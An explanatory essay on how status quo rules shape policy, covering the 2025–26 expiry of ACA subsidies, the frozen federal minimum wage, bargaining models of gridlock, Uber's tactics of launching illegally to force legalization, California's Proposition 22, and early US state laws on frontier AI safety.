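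In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson opposed the extension and could normally keep it from coming to a vote. Four Republicans from closely contested districts got around him by signing a discharge petition, which forces a vote once 218 members have signed. The bill passed on January 8 by 230 votes to 196 (Peller, Chang and Parkinson, *17 House Republicans vote with Democrats to extend Obamacare subsidies*, 2026). The subsidies had expired a week earlier. The CBO estimated that the extension would give 4 million more people insurance in 2028 and cost about $80.6 billion (The Fiscal Times, *House Passes 3-Year Extension of Obamacare Subsidies*, 2026). The Senate majority leader, John Thune, said there was "no appetite" for it in the Senate.

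### What people paid in 2026

Before the deadline, KFF had forecast that subsidized enrollees would pay 114 percent more on average to keep the same plan, or $1,904 a year instead of $888. KFF's *What We Know So Far About 2026 ACA Marketplace Enrollment* (2026) reports that the average for all enrollees rose by 58 percent, from $113 to $178 a month. This increase was smaller partly because it covers all enrollees, not just subsidized ones, and partly because many people switched to cheaper plans and those facing the steepest increases were more likely to leave. The cheaper plans cover less, and the average deductible, which patients pay before most coverage begins, rose from $2,759 to $3,786.

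Sign-ups fell by just over a million, to 23.1 million. The drop was larger among people who paid for their coverage. KFF's *How Has ACA Marketplace Enrollment Changed Across States in 2026?* (2026) counts 19.2 million of them in February, down from 21.8 million a year earlier.

The Trump administration attributed the enrollment decline to its crackdown on fraudulent and phantom enrollments. Health analysts mostly blamed the expired subsidies, according to *Obamacare Enrollment Falls by Nearly 3 Million in One Year* (Stonehill, 2026). Both may have contributed, but fraud does not easily explain some of the pattern. People earning four to five times the poverty line, who had just lost all their subsidies, made up 3 percent of sign-ups in 2025 but 27 percent of the decline. New Mexico, the only state to replace the lost subsidies in full, was also the only state where paid enrollment grew, by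 14 percent. States that run their own Marketplaces generally lost fewer people, so New Mexico's subsidies may not account for the whole difference.

Enrollment kept falling during the year. KFF's *Individual Market Enrollment Continues to Fall Through Mid-2026* (2026) reports that 20.5 million people had individual insurance, on or off the Marketplaces, in June 2026, down from 25.2 million in June 2025. The subsidies had still not returned when sign-ups for 2027 began in November, and average premiums were up another 13 percent.

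### How a sunset clause changes the bargain

Suppose a subsidy's generosity runs from 0 to 100, and two senators must both agree before it can change. One prefers 40 and the other 80. The original subsidy is 30, and an enhanced version raises it to 70.

If the enhancement is permanent, the senator at 80 can refuse any cut, and the subsidy stays at 70. If the enhancement expires, the subsidy falls back to 30 unless both senators agree on something else. Since 30 is 10 points below the other senator's ideal of 40, she will accept nothing above 50. The best her colleague can get is 50, and he may have to settle for 40. If her ideal were 30 or less, he would get no increase.

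The opponents' demands in January 2026 fit this example. Thune said that any renewal would need reforms, including income limits on who could qualify (News From The States). While the subsidies were in force, he would have needed a new law to impose such limits. Once the subsidies had expired, he could ask for the limits as a condition of renewal.

Romer and Rosenthal pointed out that an expiry date can also strengthen a program that most legislators consider indispensable. Democrats relied on a similar effect when they expected Republicans to fear the political damage from higher premiums. Some did, and KFF reports that 55 percent of Marketplace enrollees live in districts with Republican representatives. But enough Republican senators were willing to accept the expiry that the threat did not work. The shutdown gave Democrats a second threat, but it hurt people they wanted to protect, including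 federal employees who went without pay.

| Senate vote | Senators in favor | Votes needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Skinny" repeal, July 2017 | 49 | 50, plus the vice president | The ACA stayed in force |
| Budget law with Medicaid cuts, July 2025 | 50 | 50, plus the vice president | The cuts became law |
| Three-year extension of subsidies, December 2025 | 51 | 60 | The subsidies expired |

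The extension had more support in the Senate than the other two bills, but it failed by the widest margin. The filibuster stopped the extension in the Senate, though it had played only an indirect part in saving the ACA. President Trump might have vetoed the extension if it had passed.

Supporters of sunset clauses say that a program's support should be tested periodically. The subsidies had majority support in both chambers and among the public, but renewing them required a supermajority. Republican leaders could have avoided that requirement by including an extension in the July budget law, which needed only a simple majority, but they chose not to. Democrats had used the same procedure to create the subsidies but no longer controlled what went into such a bill.

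## The federal minimum wage and how a policy changes when no one amends it

Unlike the enhanced insurance subsidies, which ended on a date written into the law, the federal minimum wage has no expiry date. It has been $7.25 an hour since July 2009. Congress has never voted to cut it, but prices have risen so much that $7.25 now buys about what $5 bought then. A veto can keep a law's text the same, but inflation still changes the effect of a fixed dollar amount, so legislators who want a lower minimum wage in real terms can get one by blocking increases.

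### From 25 cents to $7.25

Congress created the federal minimum wage in 1938, a year after Elsie Parrish won her case against the Cascadian Hotel. The first rate was 25 cents an hour, about 40 percent of what factory production workers earned on average, according to figures in the Social Security Administration's *Annual Statistical Supplement, 2009* (2009). The law applied mainly to people who worked in interstate commerce or made goods for it. Laundries and large hotels came under the law only after Congress amended it in 1966.

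From the start, the minimum wage fell relative to average pay between increases. In 1939 it was 30 cents, or 48 percent of average factory pay. By 1945 the same 30 cents was only 29 percent, and Congress raised the rate to 40 cents that October. The Department of Labor's list of rates shows that the minimum stayed at $3.35 from 1981 to 1990 and at $5.15 from 1997 to 2007. President George W. Bush signed the most recent increase in May 2007 as part of a supplemental spending bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fair Labor Standards Act*. It took effect in three yearly steps, ending at $7.25. The present freeze is the longest on record, according to CEPR's *The Federal Minimum Wage Hits a Seven-Decade Low*.

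| Year | Federal minimum wage | Value in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | $1.60 | $12.62 |
| 2009 | $7.25 | About $10.60 |
| 2026 | $7.25 | $7.25 |

These values come from *Setting high standards for a federal minimum wage*, by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for a higher minimum. The institute says the rate has lost 30 percent of its purchasing power since 2009 and is at its lowest real value in 77 years. The size of the loss depends on the baseline. Adjusted for inflation, today's rate is 43 percent below the 1968 peak but above the 40-cent minimum of the late 1940s.

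Almost nobody now earns exactly $7.25 an hour, because most employers pay more. It is still the legal minimum in 20 states, where about 55 million people work. Workers in those states are nearly twice as likely as workers elsewhere to earn less than $15 an hour.

The rate was still $7.25 in November 2026, when Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. Stanton (2026) reports in *Jeffries says minimum wage must "be raised"* that they will have 54 to 56 Senate seats, so they would need at least four Republicans to end a filibuster. In an August poll, 68 percent of Americans supported a minimum of $15. President Trump has said he would consider an increase but has not committed to signing one.

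### Rules that adjust themselves

Legislators can prevent this loss by *indexing* the rate, or writing an automatic adjustment into the law. Nineteen states and the District of Columbia raise their minimum wages each year in line with prices, and Connecticut ties its rate to wages. Washington, Elsie Parrish's home state, is one of the nineteen and has the highest state minimum in the country at $17.13. By contrast, Georgia and Wyoming law still sets a minimum of $5.15, the federal rate of 1997, so the federal $7.25 applies to most workers there.

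In 1972, Congress enacted an automatic cost-of-living adjustment for Social Security, the federal pension program. Since 1975, benefits have followed consumer prices without a vote. If Congress does nothing, retirees keep their purchasing power, and anyone who wants to reduce it has to get a law passed.

A simple calculation shows how much the type of rule matters. Suppose two senators must both agree to any change in the minimum wage. One wants it to be worth $6 in today's money and the other wants $12. The law sets it at $9, halfway between them. Over the next twenty years, prices rise by 50 percent and wages by 80 percent.

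| Rule | Rate after 20 years | Value in today's money | Distance from the $6 senator | Distance from the $12 senator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in dollars | $9.00 | $6.00 | $0 | $6.00 |
| Indexed to prices | $13.50 | $9.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Indexed to wages | $16.20 | $10.80 | $4.80 | $1.20 |

Each senator has the same veto in all three cases, and nobody can change the rate because every value from $6 to $12 is inside the gridlock interval. If the rate is fixed, the first senator gets exactly what she wants by blocking every increase. If the law ties the rate to wages, her colleague blocks every cut, and the rate moves closer each year to what that senator wants.

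Galvin and Hacker (2020) note in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* that drift can move a policy out of the gridlock interval even if no legislator changes their mind. That would happen here once the real value of the fixed rate fell below $6.

### Oversight or deliberate neglect?

The political scientist Jacob Hacker made drift a central idea in the study of welfare programs. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, Hacker (2004) accepted Paul Pierson's finding that most American programs had survived the attacks of the 1980s, but he thought Pierson had paid too much attention to votes on cutting them. Earnings had become less stable, more families had a single parent, and fewer low-paid workers had health insurance through their jobs. Programs with unchanged rules therefore protected people against a smaller share of the risks they faced, which he called drift.

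One of his examples is a clause that hardly anyone noticed in the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), which Congress passed in 1974 mainly to regulate company pensions. The clause exempted health plans from state regulation if employers paid the claims themselves. Companies rushed to set up such plans, which also freed them from sharing costs with other firms. When states later tried to cover more of the uninsured, the exemption hindered them. By then employers knew how much it benefited them, and they lobbied successfully to keep it.

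Neglect is probably deliberate when people know that a gap has opened, a workable remedy is available, and someone with the power to block it does so. Galvin and Hacker list similar signs among the features of drift. They add that drift doesn't require active blocking, since an update may have too few supporters, or its supporters may care more about something else.

The minimum wage clearly meets the first two conditions. Trump himself has called $7.25 "a very low number". Senior Democrats have been introducing bills to raise the rate for more than a decade, and the latest version would raise it to $17 in 2030 and then tie it to the median wage. The evidence that opponents blocked an increase is more mixed. Democrats briefly held 60 Senate seats around the time the $7.25 rate took effect, and they used them to pass the Affordable Care Act but did not index the wage. That looks more like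 a choice of priorities than obstruction. Since 2010, any bill subject to the filibuster has needed votes from both parties, so opponents have had the means to stop an increase.

Legislators may also have honest reasons for deliberately leaving the minimum wage alone. Some believe that a high minimum wage eliminates jobs, and Trump has argued that one figure can't suit both Mississippi and New York. But the Economic Policy Institute reads three decades of research as showing little or no loss of employment, even where the minimum is well over half the median wage. Opponents could argue for a vote to cut the rate, but drift makes that unnecessary. Galvin and Hacker point out that voters usually find it harder to notice a blocked update, and to trace it to anyone, than the repeal of a law.

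### When today's decision becomes tomorrow's baseline

Unlike the two senators above, who care only about the value of the wage, real legislators also think about the position they will bargain from next time. Dziuda and Loeper (2011), in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*, model two players who repeatedly choose between two policies while circumstances change. The policy they choose stays in force until both agree to switch. In the paper's example, fiscal conservatives who would like more public spending in a recession may still vote against it because they expect liberals to veto a return to lower spending afterward.

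Suppose a legislator from a coastal city and one from a factory town are considering a carbon tax, which charges companies for the carbon dioxide they emit. No tax exists now, and both must agree to introduce or repeal one. The economy is normal this year and is equally likely to be normal or in recession next year. The numbers are how much better or worse each legislator thinks a year with the tax is than a year without it.

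| | Normal year | Recession |
|---|---|---|
| City legislator | +21 | +1 |
| Factory-town legislator | +6 | −14 |

The second year is the last in this example, so each legislator votes for the policy he or she prefers that year. In a normal year both want the tax, so they keep or introduce it. In a recession she wants the tax and he doesn't. Either can block a change, so the tax stays if it already exists and isn't introduced if it doesn't.

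In the first year, both prefer having the tax to not having it. If he agrees to it, he gains 6 now and can expect −4 next year (half of 6 plus half of −14), for a total of 2. If he refuses, he gains nothing now and can expect 3 next year (half of 6 plus half of 0), for a total of 3. He therefore votes against the tax, even though he favors it this year.

More generally, let *g* be his gain from the policy this year, *p* the chance that the two will disagree next year, *c* his loss next year if they disagree and he is stuck with the policy, and *δ* the weight he gives next year relative to this one. He refuses whenever *g* < *δpc*. Here *g* is 6, *δ* is 1, *p* is ½ and *c* is 14, so he refuses because 6 is less than 7.

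Over many periods, this caution reinforces itself. If each player expects the other to resist change, the baseline will probably last longer, which gives both more reason to fight over it. In one of Dziuda and Loeper's numerical examples, both players prefer the same policy on average. Their preferences conflict 34 percent of the time, but their votes conflict 77 percent.

Supermajority rules make this worse. An earlier version of the paper, Dziuda and Loeper (2010), shows that a higher threshold blocks more changes both because each change needs more votes and because each voter becomes more protective of the status quo. Under US budget rules, some measures that increase the deficit need 60 Senate votes, while those that reduce it need only a simple majority. A senator who would otherwise accept a spending cut in good times may refuse it because restoring the money later would take 60 votes.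 Dziuda and Loeper suggest that such one-sided rules could therefore backfire and hinder deficit reduction.

One remedy is a baseline that doesn't depend on the last decision. If the carbon tax lapsed after a year, the factory-town legislator would accept it, because he could refuse to renew it in a recession. His expected total would rise from 3 to 9, and hers from 10.5 to 31.5. But a policy's supporters may lose a program that most people still want, as the health-insurance subsidies show. Dziuda and Loeper also find that a fixed baseline can do worse than an inherited one when changes in conditions last a long time. They suggest that the baseline could instead follow the state of the economy, as it does when a law ties benefits to inflation.

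### Choosing a worse policy because it is easier to repeal

*Gridlock and Inefficient Policy Instruments* (Austen-Smith, Dziuda and colleagues, 2018) adds a third option that everyone considers worse than the best available policy. Economists generally think a carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than rules on which equipment companies must use. Suppose the two legislators could adopt equipment rules instead, and each values them at 2 points less than the tax in any year.

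In a normal year, the rules are worth 19 to the city legislator and 4 to her colleague, so both prefer them to no policy. In a recession, the rules are worth −1 to her and −16 to him, so both prefer no policy. She would then let him repeal the rules, though she would have vetoed the repeal of a tax. If she makes the proposal, however, she will offer to replace the rules with the tax, and he will accept because the tax is worth −14 to him and the rules −16. If each is equally likely to make the proposal, he expects −7 in a recession, instead of the −14 he would get if the tax were already in place.

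| What they adopt in the first year | His expected total over two years | Her expected total over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax | 2 | 32 |
| Nothing | 3 | 10.5 |
| Equipment rules | 3.5 | 29.75 |

He refuses the tax but accepts the rules, and both end up better off than with nothing. In a second normal year they replace the rules with the tax.

This works only under certain conditions. If the two legislators disagreed much more strongly, she would defend even the inefficient rules in a recession, and he would gain nothing by accepting them. In a stable economy, neither would accept inefficiency to get a policy that is easy to undo. Side payments would also remove the problem, since she could compensate him for accepting the tax.

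Austen-Smith and colleagues apply the model to the Obama years, when Republicans blocked a market-based climate policy and the administration regulated power plants instead. They suggest that some Republicans may have expected regulations to be easier to repeal than a market-based policy. One conservative commentator called a carbon tax "a one-way door". But the administration issued the regulations itself, so this is not a clear example of two sides agreeing on a worse policy. Voters' dislike of new taxes could also explain the Republicans' choice.

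A minimum wage fixed in dollars may have a similar appeal. Inflation slowly undoes each increase, so it is a poor way to guarantee a steady minimum, but a legislator who is wary of high minimums might accept a raise that she would refuse if it were indexed to inflation. This could help explain why Congress has raised the rate many times and never indexed it.

### Does a bias toward the status quo favor elites?

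In a 2026 report for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, the political scientists Nathan Kelly and Jana Morgan use the minimum wage to illustrate their argument that "status quo bias is elite bias" when inequality is high. They argue that wealthy people did well under the existing rules and have the money to block new ones.

Kelly and Morgan compared the share of income going to the top 1 percent with an index of how much important legislation Congress passed. Over most of the twentieth century, inequality tended to be higher when Congress did less, with a correlation of 0.61. They also estimated the effect of inaction between 1939 and 2006, controlling for taxes, party control, union membership and other factors. Inaction had no detectable effect when inequality was low, but it was associated with rising inequality when the top 1 percent already had a moderate or large share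 of income.

They acknowledge that this doesn't prove causation. Inequality and inaction both grew after 1980, so a third factor could have caused both. The estimates also end three years before the current minimum wage took effect, and they measure market income, which leaves out most of what government benefits do for people with low incomes.

Drift doesn't always help the wealthy. If a law exempts the first $1 million of an estate from tax and nobody updates the figure, inflation will gradually subject more estates to the tax. Wealthy families then need a new law, which opponents can block with a veto. Galvin and Hacker describe federal disability insurance as a program that expanded through drift.

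Congress indexed the tax brackets in 1981, which stopped inflation from raising income taxes, but it has never indexed the minimum wage. This fits a narrower version of Kelly and Morgan's claim, in which people with more influence find it easier to get an outdated rule fixed. Kelly and Morgan would make all legislation easier to pass, even though opponents could then repeal progressive laws more easily too, because they think policy should follow changes in public opinion, whichever side benefits. This could hurt people with low incomes. For example, the failed attempt to repeal the Affordable Care Act might have succeeded if legislation were easier to pass.

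People who lose from drift can also look for help outside Congress. Thirty states now have minimum wages above the federal rate, and many raised theirs after a campaign called Fight for $15. The Republican-controlled states of Florida, Missouri and Nebraska have reached $15 through ballot measures. By the end of 2028, more than half of American workers will live in a state with a minimum of at least $15.

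States could raise their own minimum wages because federal law lets them exceed the federal minimum. ERISA gave them much less freedom to act, so they could not step in when Congress declined to revise the law's exemption.

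## Uber and technologies that are legal until someone acts

A company with a new kind of business can benefit when lawmakers do nothing. If no law forbids what it does, it can start without permission, and its opponents have to get a law passed to stop it. An activity has *default legality* if people may do it until someone prohibits it. Most new products, from kitchen gadgets to AI chatbots, have reached American buyers this way. Uber is a harder case because taxi laws in many cities already forbade what it did. It still benefited when officials didn't act, because a ban has little effect until somebody enforces it.

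### When the seller has to wait

American law treats new medicines the opposite way. A company can't sell one until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it as safe and effective, a requirement known as *premarket approval*. If the agency does nothing, the drug stays off the market, so delay hurts the seller.

Before 1962, delay by the FDA helped drug companies. Under a 1938 law, a company could normally start selling a new drug 60 days after applying, unless the FDA objected. In September 1960, the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, distrusted the safety evidence, but to keep the drug off the market she had to tell the company before each deadline that its application was incomplete. By the time Merrell gave up in March 1962, doctors abroad had found that the drug caused severe birth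 defects. Later that year, Congress made the FDA's approval a condition of sale, so a slow review now keeps a drug off the market.

Approval rules also make patients wait for good drugs, and they can shut out businesses that nobody had in mind when writing them. *Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption* (Biber, Light and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from solar power. Florida required a state certificate for any retail sale of electricity, however small. This kept out companies that install their own panels on customers' roofs and sell the power to those customers. In other states, including Iowa, such companies could operate because the rules for electric utilities did not cover them.

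### Growing "too big to ban"

In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2016), the law professors Barry and Pollman study companies that enter a business knowing they will have to change the law. These companies often start in a legal gray area or break the law. They can argue that officials could not have meant the rules to cover a technology that didn't exist when they wrote them. They then try to grow "too big to ban" before anyone stops them, even at a loss. Uber sometimes cut fares so far that it was in effect paying people to ride.

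When officials do act, Uber asks its customers to complain. Virginia's motor vehicle department once ordered Uber to stop operating in the state. Uber sent its users the contact details of the official involved, and hundreds emailed him. The company also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone. The law had not changed, but Barry and Pollman point out that a credible promise not to enforce a law is as useful to a company as repeal.

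They expect this strategy to work best for a business that can add customers cheaply, reach them easily and appeal to many kinds of people. Affluent customers help because laws are more likely to change when people with high incomes want them to. Drivers who need the money make the campaign more sympathetic.

The type of law matters too. A company can treat fines as a business expense, but its executives will be more careful if they could go to prison. In some states, running an unlicensed money-transfer business is a felony, and mobile-payment companies have been less willing to test those laws. Barry and Pollman also think that state and local laws are easier to change than national ones, and that popularity impresses elected officials more than judges. The music-sharing service Napster was popular, but record companies sued it in federal court for copyright infringement, and it went bankrupt.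 The law professor Kang adds in *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* that the strategy works only when the government enforces the law, because a competitor with the right to sue has no reason to care how popular the company is.

### How Uber got into Portland

A city ordinance in Portland, Oregon, blocked Uber's original service, which used professional drivers. According to Barry and Pollman, Uber first campaigned to change the ordinance without breaking it. It gave away ice cream for a day, which produced a list of likely supporters, and almost 1,700 people signed a petition to let it operate. In 2014, Uber opened across the river in Vancouver, Washington, and then in several of Portland's suburbs, but Portland still did not let it operate in the city.

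That December, without the city's permission, Uber launched UberX, in which people drive passengers in their own cars. More than 7,000 people signed a new petition in four hours. The city sued, and its inspectors tried to catch drivers by booking rides. Uber used a program called Greyball to identify the inspectors and show them cars that weren't there. It then agreed to suspend the service for a few months while the city rewrote its rules. In April 2015, the city council voted 3 to 2 to let Uber and its main competitor, Lyft, operate on a trial basis, and later made the arrangement permanent. The mayor complained that Uber had "surrounded us".

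Before the launch, Uber was asking residents to support a service they had never had in their city. After it launched illegally, a ban would have taken rides from passengers and income from drivers. The welfare programs that Paul Pierson studied likewise gave people benefits they could lose.

### How UberPop lost in the Netherlands

Dutch taxi drivers need a license, which requires training and a medical certificate. In July 2014, Uber launched UberPop, which let people without a taxi license drive passengers in their own cars. The national transport inspectorate ordered Uber that November to stop or pay penalties. In December, a judge agreed that Uber had broken the law, according to a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

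UberPop kept operating. When a member of parliament asked why, the government replied that Uber and its drivers were responsible for obeying the law and that inspectors were still pursuing them. This effort was limited. According to the government's answers to the Tweede Kamer, the inspectorate had the equivalent of about 20 full-time staff to police the country's taxis and buses. In six months, it carried out 14 operations against illegal taxis and penalized ten UberPop drivers, each of whom would owe €10,000 if caught again.

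Uber paid €450,000 in fines over UberPop in the Netherlands in 2015 (DutchNews.nl, *Uber paid €450,000 in Dutch fines last year*, 2016), while also lobbying members of parliament to legalize the service. A government evaluation advised against legalizing it, and in November 2015 Uber withdrew UberPop and kept only its services with licensed drivers. Pelzer, Frenken and Boon (2019), in *Institutional entrepreneurship in the platform economy*, conclude that Uber couldn't turn its popularity with users into a change in the law. They attribute this partly to the strength of the existing taxi regime and partly to Uber's various tactics fitting together poorly.

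The outcome also fits Barry and Pollman's conditions. The taxi law was national, so Uber could not put pressure on a reluctant city by first winning over the cities around it, and breaking the law was a crime. Uber settled the criminal case in 2019 for about €2.3 million, according to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Uber pays more than 2.3 million for violating taxi act* (2019). Only €309,409 of this was Uber's net commission from UberPop, and the rest was fines. The person responsible for launching UberPop did 90 hours of community service.

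Slow enforcement let UberPop run for 16 months but couldn't make the service legal. Uber needed the Dutch parliament to change the license requirement, and parliament could refuse by doing nothing.

### Why a ban was not enough

In some places, the law had not caught up with Uber's new technology, as its supporters sometimes say, but in many others the written rules were against it. Regulators and courts repeatedly decided that taxi laws applied to Uber. Uber still had an advantage because somebody had to catch its drivers, bring a case and keep pursuing it to enforce those laws.

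| Activity | What happens if officials do nothing | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|
| Selling a new drug, 1938–62 | Sales can begin after 60 days | The company that applied |
| Selling a new drug since 1962 | The drug stays off the market | Sellers of competing drugs |
| A new business that no law forbids | It continues legally | The new business |
| UberX in Portland, December 2014 | It continues illegally | Uber |

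The law protected taxi owners in Portland from new competitors, much as it protects the maker of an established drug. But a new drug can't be sold openly to pharmacies until the FDA approves it, whereas Uber was already operating, so taxi owners depended on inspectors and judges to remove it.

Even officials who acted didn't always stop Uber. The business ethicist Hughes notes in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship, Fair Competition, and Obeying the Law* that Uber and Lyft paid about $4 million in fines in Miami-Dade County and kept operating. In Philadelphia, they operated in violation of a court injunction. Both places eventually legalized them.

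Tzur (2019), in *Uber Über regulation?*, found that 31 of the 40 largest cities in the United States (77.5 percent) approved services like Uber. Cities rarely enforced the law harshly, even when the companies were operating illegally. Existing interest groups, such as taxi companies, limited this acceptance only somewhat. Tzur's explanation is that Uber and its competitors solved a problem that usually keeps consumers out of politics. Each passenger has little to gain from organizing a campaign, but a company that expects to profit from one can pay for it and tell passengers what to do.

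The figure of 77.5 percent doesn't show how many cities would have approved the services if the companies had waited for permission. Some might have done so because residents wanted a better alternative to taxis. States were also writing their own rules, and by June 2017, 48 states and the District of Columbia had passed laws on ride-hailing, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (2017).

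Marxist Sociology Blog's *We Break It, You Buy It* (2022) reports that a tough response to Uber's illegal entry was most likely in cities where taxi regulation had been strong and drivers protested. Cities that Uber entered later also tended to respond more firmly, apparently because they had seen the problems elsewhere.

New York could still restrict Uber after the company had grown too big to ban. In 2015, Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed limiting the number of Uber's cars. Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed a 25-minute wait for every ride, and city hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days. The city dropped the plan. But in August 2018, the city council voted to limit the number of ride-hailing cars and regulate drivers' pay, according to Chauffeur Driven's *A World Tour of For-Hire and TNC Regulation*.

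Biber and colleagues point out that regulators can apply the old rules to a new business or write new ones, as well as ban it or leave it alone. They suggest starting from the principle that rules should not favor one way of organizing a business over another. For example, a city might require the same insurance for any paying passenger, whether the car belongs to a taxi company or to the driver. If the city enforces the old rules only against taxis, it gives an advantage to the company that broke them.

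### California's Proposition 22

Companies that benefit from a change in the law may try to keep the new rule for themselves. The electric-car maker Tesla fought state laws that required manufacturers to sell through independent dealers. Barry and Pollman report that New Jersey eventually let Tesla open four dealerships of its own, under a law that covered only zero-emission manufacturers licensed there before 2014. Tesla was essentially the only company that qualified. In California, Uber and its allies won a favorable rule that was stronger than Tesla's because legislators could hardly change it.

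Uber had always treated its drivers as independent contractors, who don't have an employee's right to a minimum wage, overtime pay or unemployment insurance. In 2019, California's legislature passed a law, AB5, that made this classification much harder to defend. Under AB5, a worker counts as an employee unless the company proves three things, one of which is that the work is outside its usual business. Uber said its business was technology, so driving was outside it.

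AB5 took effect in January 2020, but Uber and Lyft did not reclassify their drivers, so once again somebody had to make them comply. The state's attorney general and three cities sued in May. In August, a judge ordered the companies to treat drivers as employees. The companies threatened to suspend service in California, and an appeals court put the order on hold.

The companies were now likely to lose if the law stayed the same, so they asked voters to change it. With other delivery and ride-hailing firms, they spent about $200 million on Proposition 22, a ballot measure to classify their drivers as contractors. Under the measure, drivers would earn at least 120 percent of the minimum wage, but only for the time between accepting a job and finishing it. Some would also get money toward health insurance. In November 2020, about 59 percent of voters approved it.

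Proposition 22 needed only a simple majority to pass. The legislature can amend it only in ways that further its purpose, and only by a seven-eighths vote in each house. That takes 35 of 40 senators and 70 of 80 Assembly members, so six senators can block an amendment that everyone else supports.

Proposition 22 would be hard to change even without its seven-eighths rule. California's constitution normally bars the legislature from amending a measure that voters adopted unless voters agree or the measure itself allows it. Without the seven-eighths clause, legislators would have needed voters' approval for every amendment. Legislators can still ask voters to approve an amendment, and voters can repeal Proposition 22 by a simple majority, but opponents would have to win a statewide campaign against companies that have already shown they will spend heavily.

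A group of drivers and a labor union challenged the measure in court. They argued that the state constitution gives the legislature unlimited power over workers' compensation, which pays for injuries on the job, and that a ballot measure couldn't take drivers out of that system. A trial judge agreed in 2021, but an appeals court mostly reversed the decision. In July 2024, the California Supreme Court unanimously upheld the rule that drivers are contractors, because voters share the legislature's power to make law on workers' compensation. It did not decide whether the seven-eighths rule could stop the legislature from giving drivers workers' compensation later.

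The appeals court had also struck down a clause that would have applied the seven-eighths rule to laws on collective bargaining. This allowed the legislature to pass a law by an ordinary majority in 2025 that lets drivers unionize while remaining contractors. Uber and Lyft accepted it as part of a deal that also reduced the insurance they had to carry. But as before AB5, the companies can keep drivers classified as contractors if the other side fails to act, and this time that rule is written into law.

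### Is it wrong to break a law in order to change it?

Hughes argues that in a democracy this strategy is presumptively unethical. A business expects other people to respect its property, including its bank accounts and offices. Much of that property exists only because of the law, and the law also sets the terms on which businesses may compete. A company that ignores those terms while relying on its own legal rights is demanding that others respect the law when it won't do so itself.

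He compares two ways of breaking the drinking-age law. A parent in Pennsylvania who gives a 20-year-old a glass of wine at home takes nothing from anyone else. A bar that serves the same person gains an advantage over bars that obey the law. In the same way, an Uber driver without a taxi license competes with people who spent money and time to get one.

Hughes thinks businesses may disobey plainly unjust laws, such as those that required racial segregation. But he thinks a business has a duty to obey a law if reasonable people can defend it in good faith, there is a democratic way to change it, and the business relies on substantial property rights of its own. The democratic process does not have to work well. Hughes has serious doubts about the fairness of Philadelphia's taxi rules, but he still concludes that UberX was wrong to operate there illegally.

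Kang takes a more favorable view. He argues that taxi rules often protected existing companies from competition and that voters rarely had reason to think about them. When Uber ignored the rules, officials had to decide in public whether to keep them, and people could judge the new service from experience. He doesn't claim that companies like Uber should always win. Electric-scooter companies tried similar tactics with less success.

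The history of New York's taxis supports his view. Barry and Pollman note that the number of taxi licenses rose from about 12,000 to 13,000 in 75 years, while Uber added almost 12,000 cars in four. License holders had much to lose from competition and lobbied against it, but few passengers would have gone to a council meeting about a long wait for a cab. A duty to use the normal political process can therefore favor whoever already controls it. In Portland, Uber campaigned lawfully without gaining entry, then launched illegally, and within five months the council voted to allow it.

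But the people who judged the service were not neutral, because they were already used to low fares subsidized by investors and Uber chose what to tell them through its app. Some of the harms also took time to appear. According to the Marxist Sociology Blog, a report on assaults by Uber drivers helped persuade cities to act. The blog links the assaults to the company's refusal to follow local standards for background checks. Cities learned about the risks of ride-hailing after passengers had been hurt, unlike in the case of thalidomide, which Kelsey's caution kept off the American market.

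Uber also didn't always accept the public's judgment. In May 2016, Austin, Texas, held a vote on whether to replace its rules for ride-hailing, which included fingerprint checks for drivers. Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million on the campaign and lost, 56 percent to 44. They left the city and lobbied the state legislature, which overrode Austin's rules a year later. Both companies then came back.

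## AI law in the United States from 2023 to 2026, and who gains when Congress does not act

Opponents of state AI laws have been asking Congress to *preempt* those laws, which means displacing them with a federal law on the same subject. The Texas legislature did much the same to Austin.

By early December 2026, Congress had still not passed a general law on the safety of advanced AI, but the effect of its inaction had changed. At first, inaction left developers free to build and release what they liked. Once states began to regulate AI, it protected the states' laws. In June 2026, the Trump administration used existing powers to make a company withdraw two models, and the president remains free to do so again if Congress still does not act.

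### The years before the state laws

OpenAI didn't need anyone's permission to release ChatGPT in November 2022. General laws on fraud, injury and copyright applied to AI companies, but no American law dealt specifically with the dangers of the most capable systems, known as *frontier* models. Developers therefore had the advantage that their products were legal by default, and unlike Uber, they usually didn't have to break a licensing law.

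President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that the order contained only two main categories of regulation for AI and cloud companies. Donald Trump, who had campaigned on repealing the order, repealed it in January 2025 without needing a vote in Congress.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and the legislature did not override him. Anyone who wanted limits on frontier AI in these years had to get a bill past everyone with the power to block it, and developers gained whenever one of them refused.

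### California, New York and Illinois

States then passed more modest laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while those that resembled the industry's existing practices became law. The three main laws cover large developers of frontier models. Frontier models are those trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

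| State law | Core duty for large developers | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Publish a safety framework, and undergo an independent audit every year | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

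A safety framework is a document explaining how a company tests for catastrophic risks and what it does about them. Bullock points out in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that a company can obey California's law without revealing much. Elon Musk often warns about superintelligence, but his company xAI publishes only a brief, general framework, and California cannot realistically make it write a better one.

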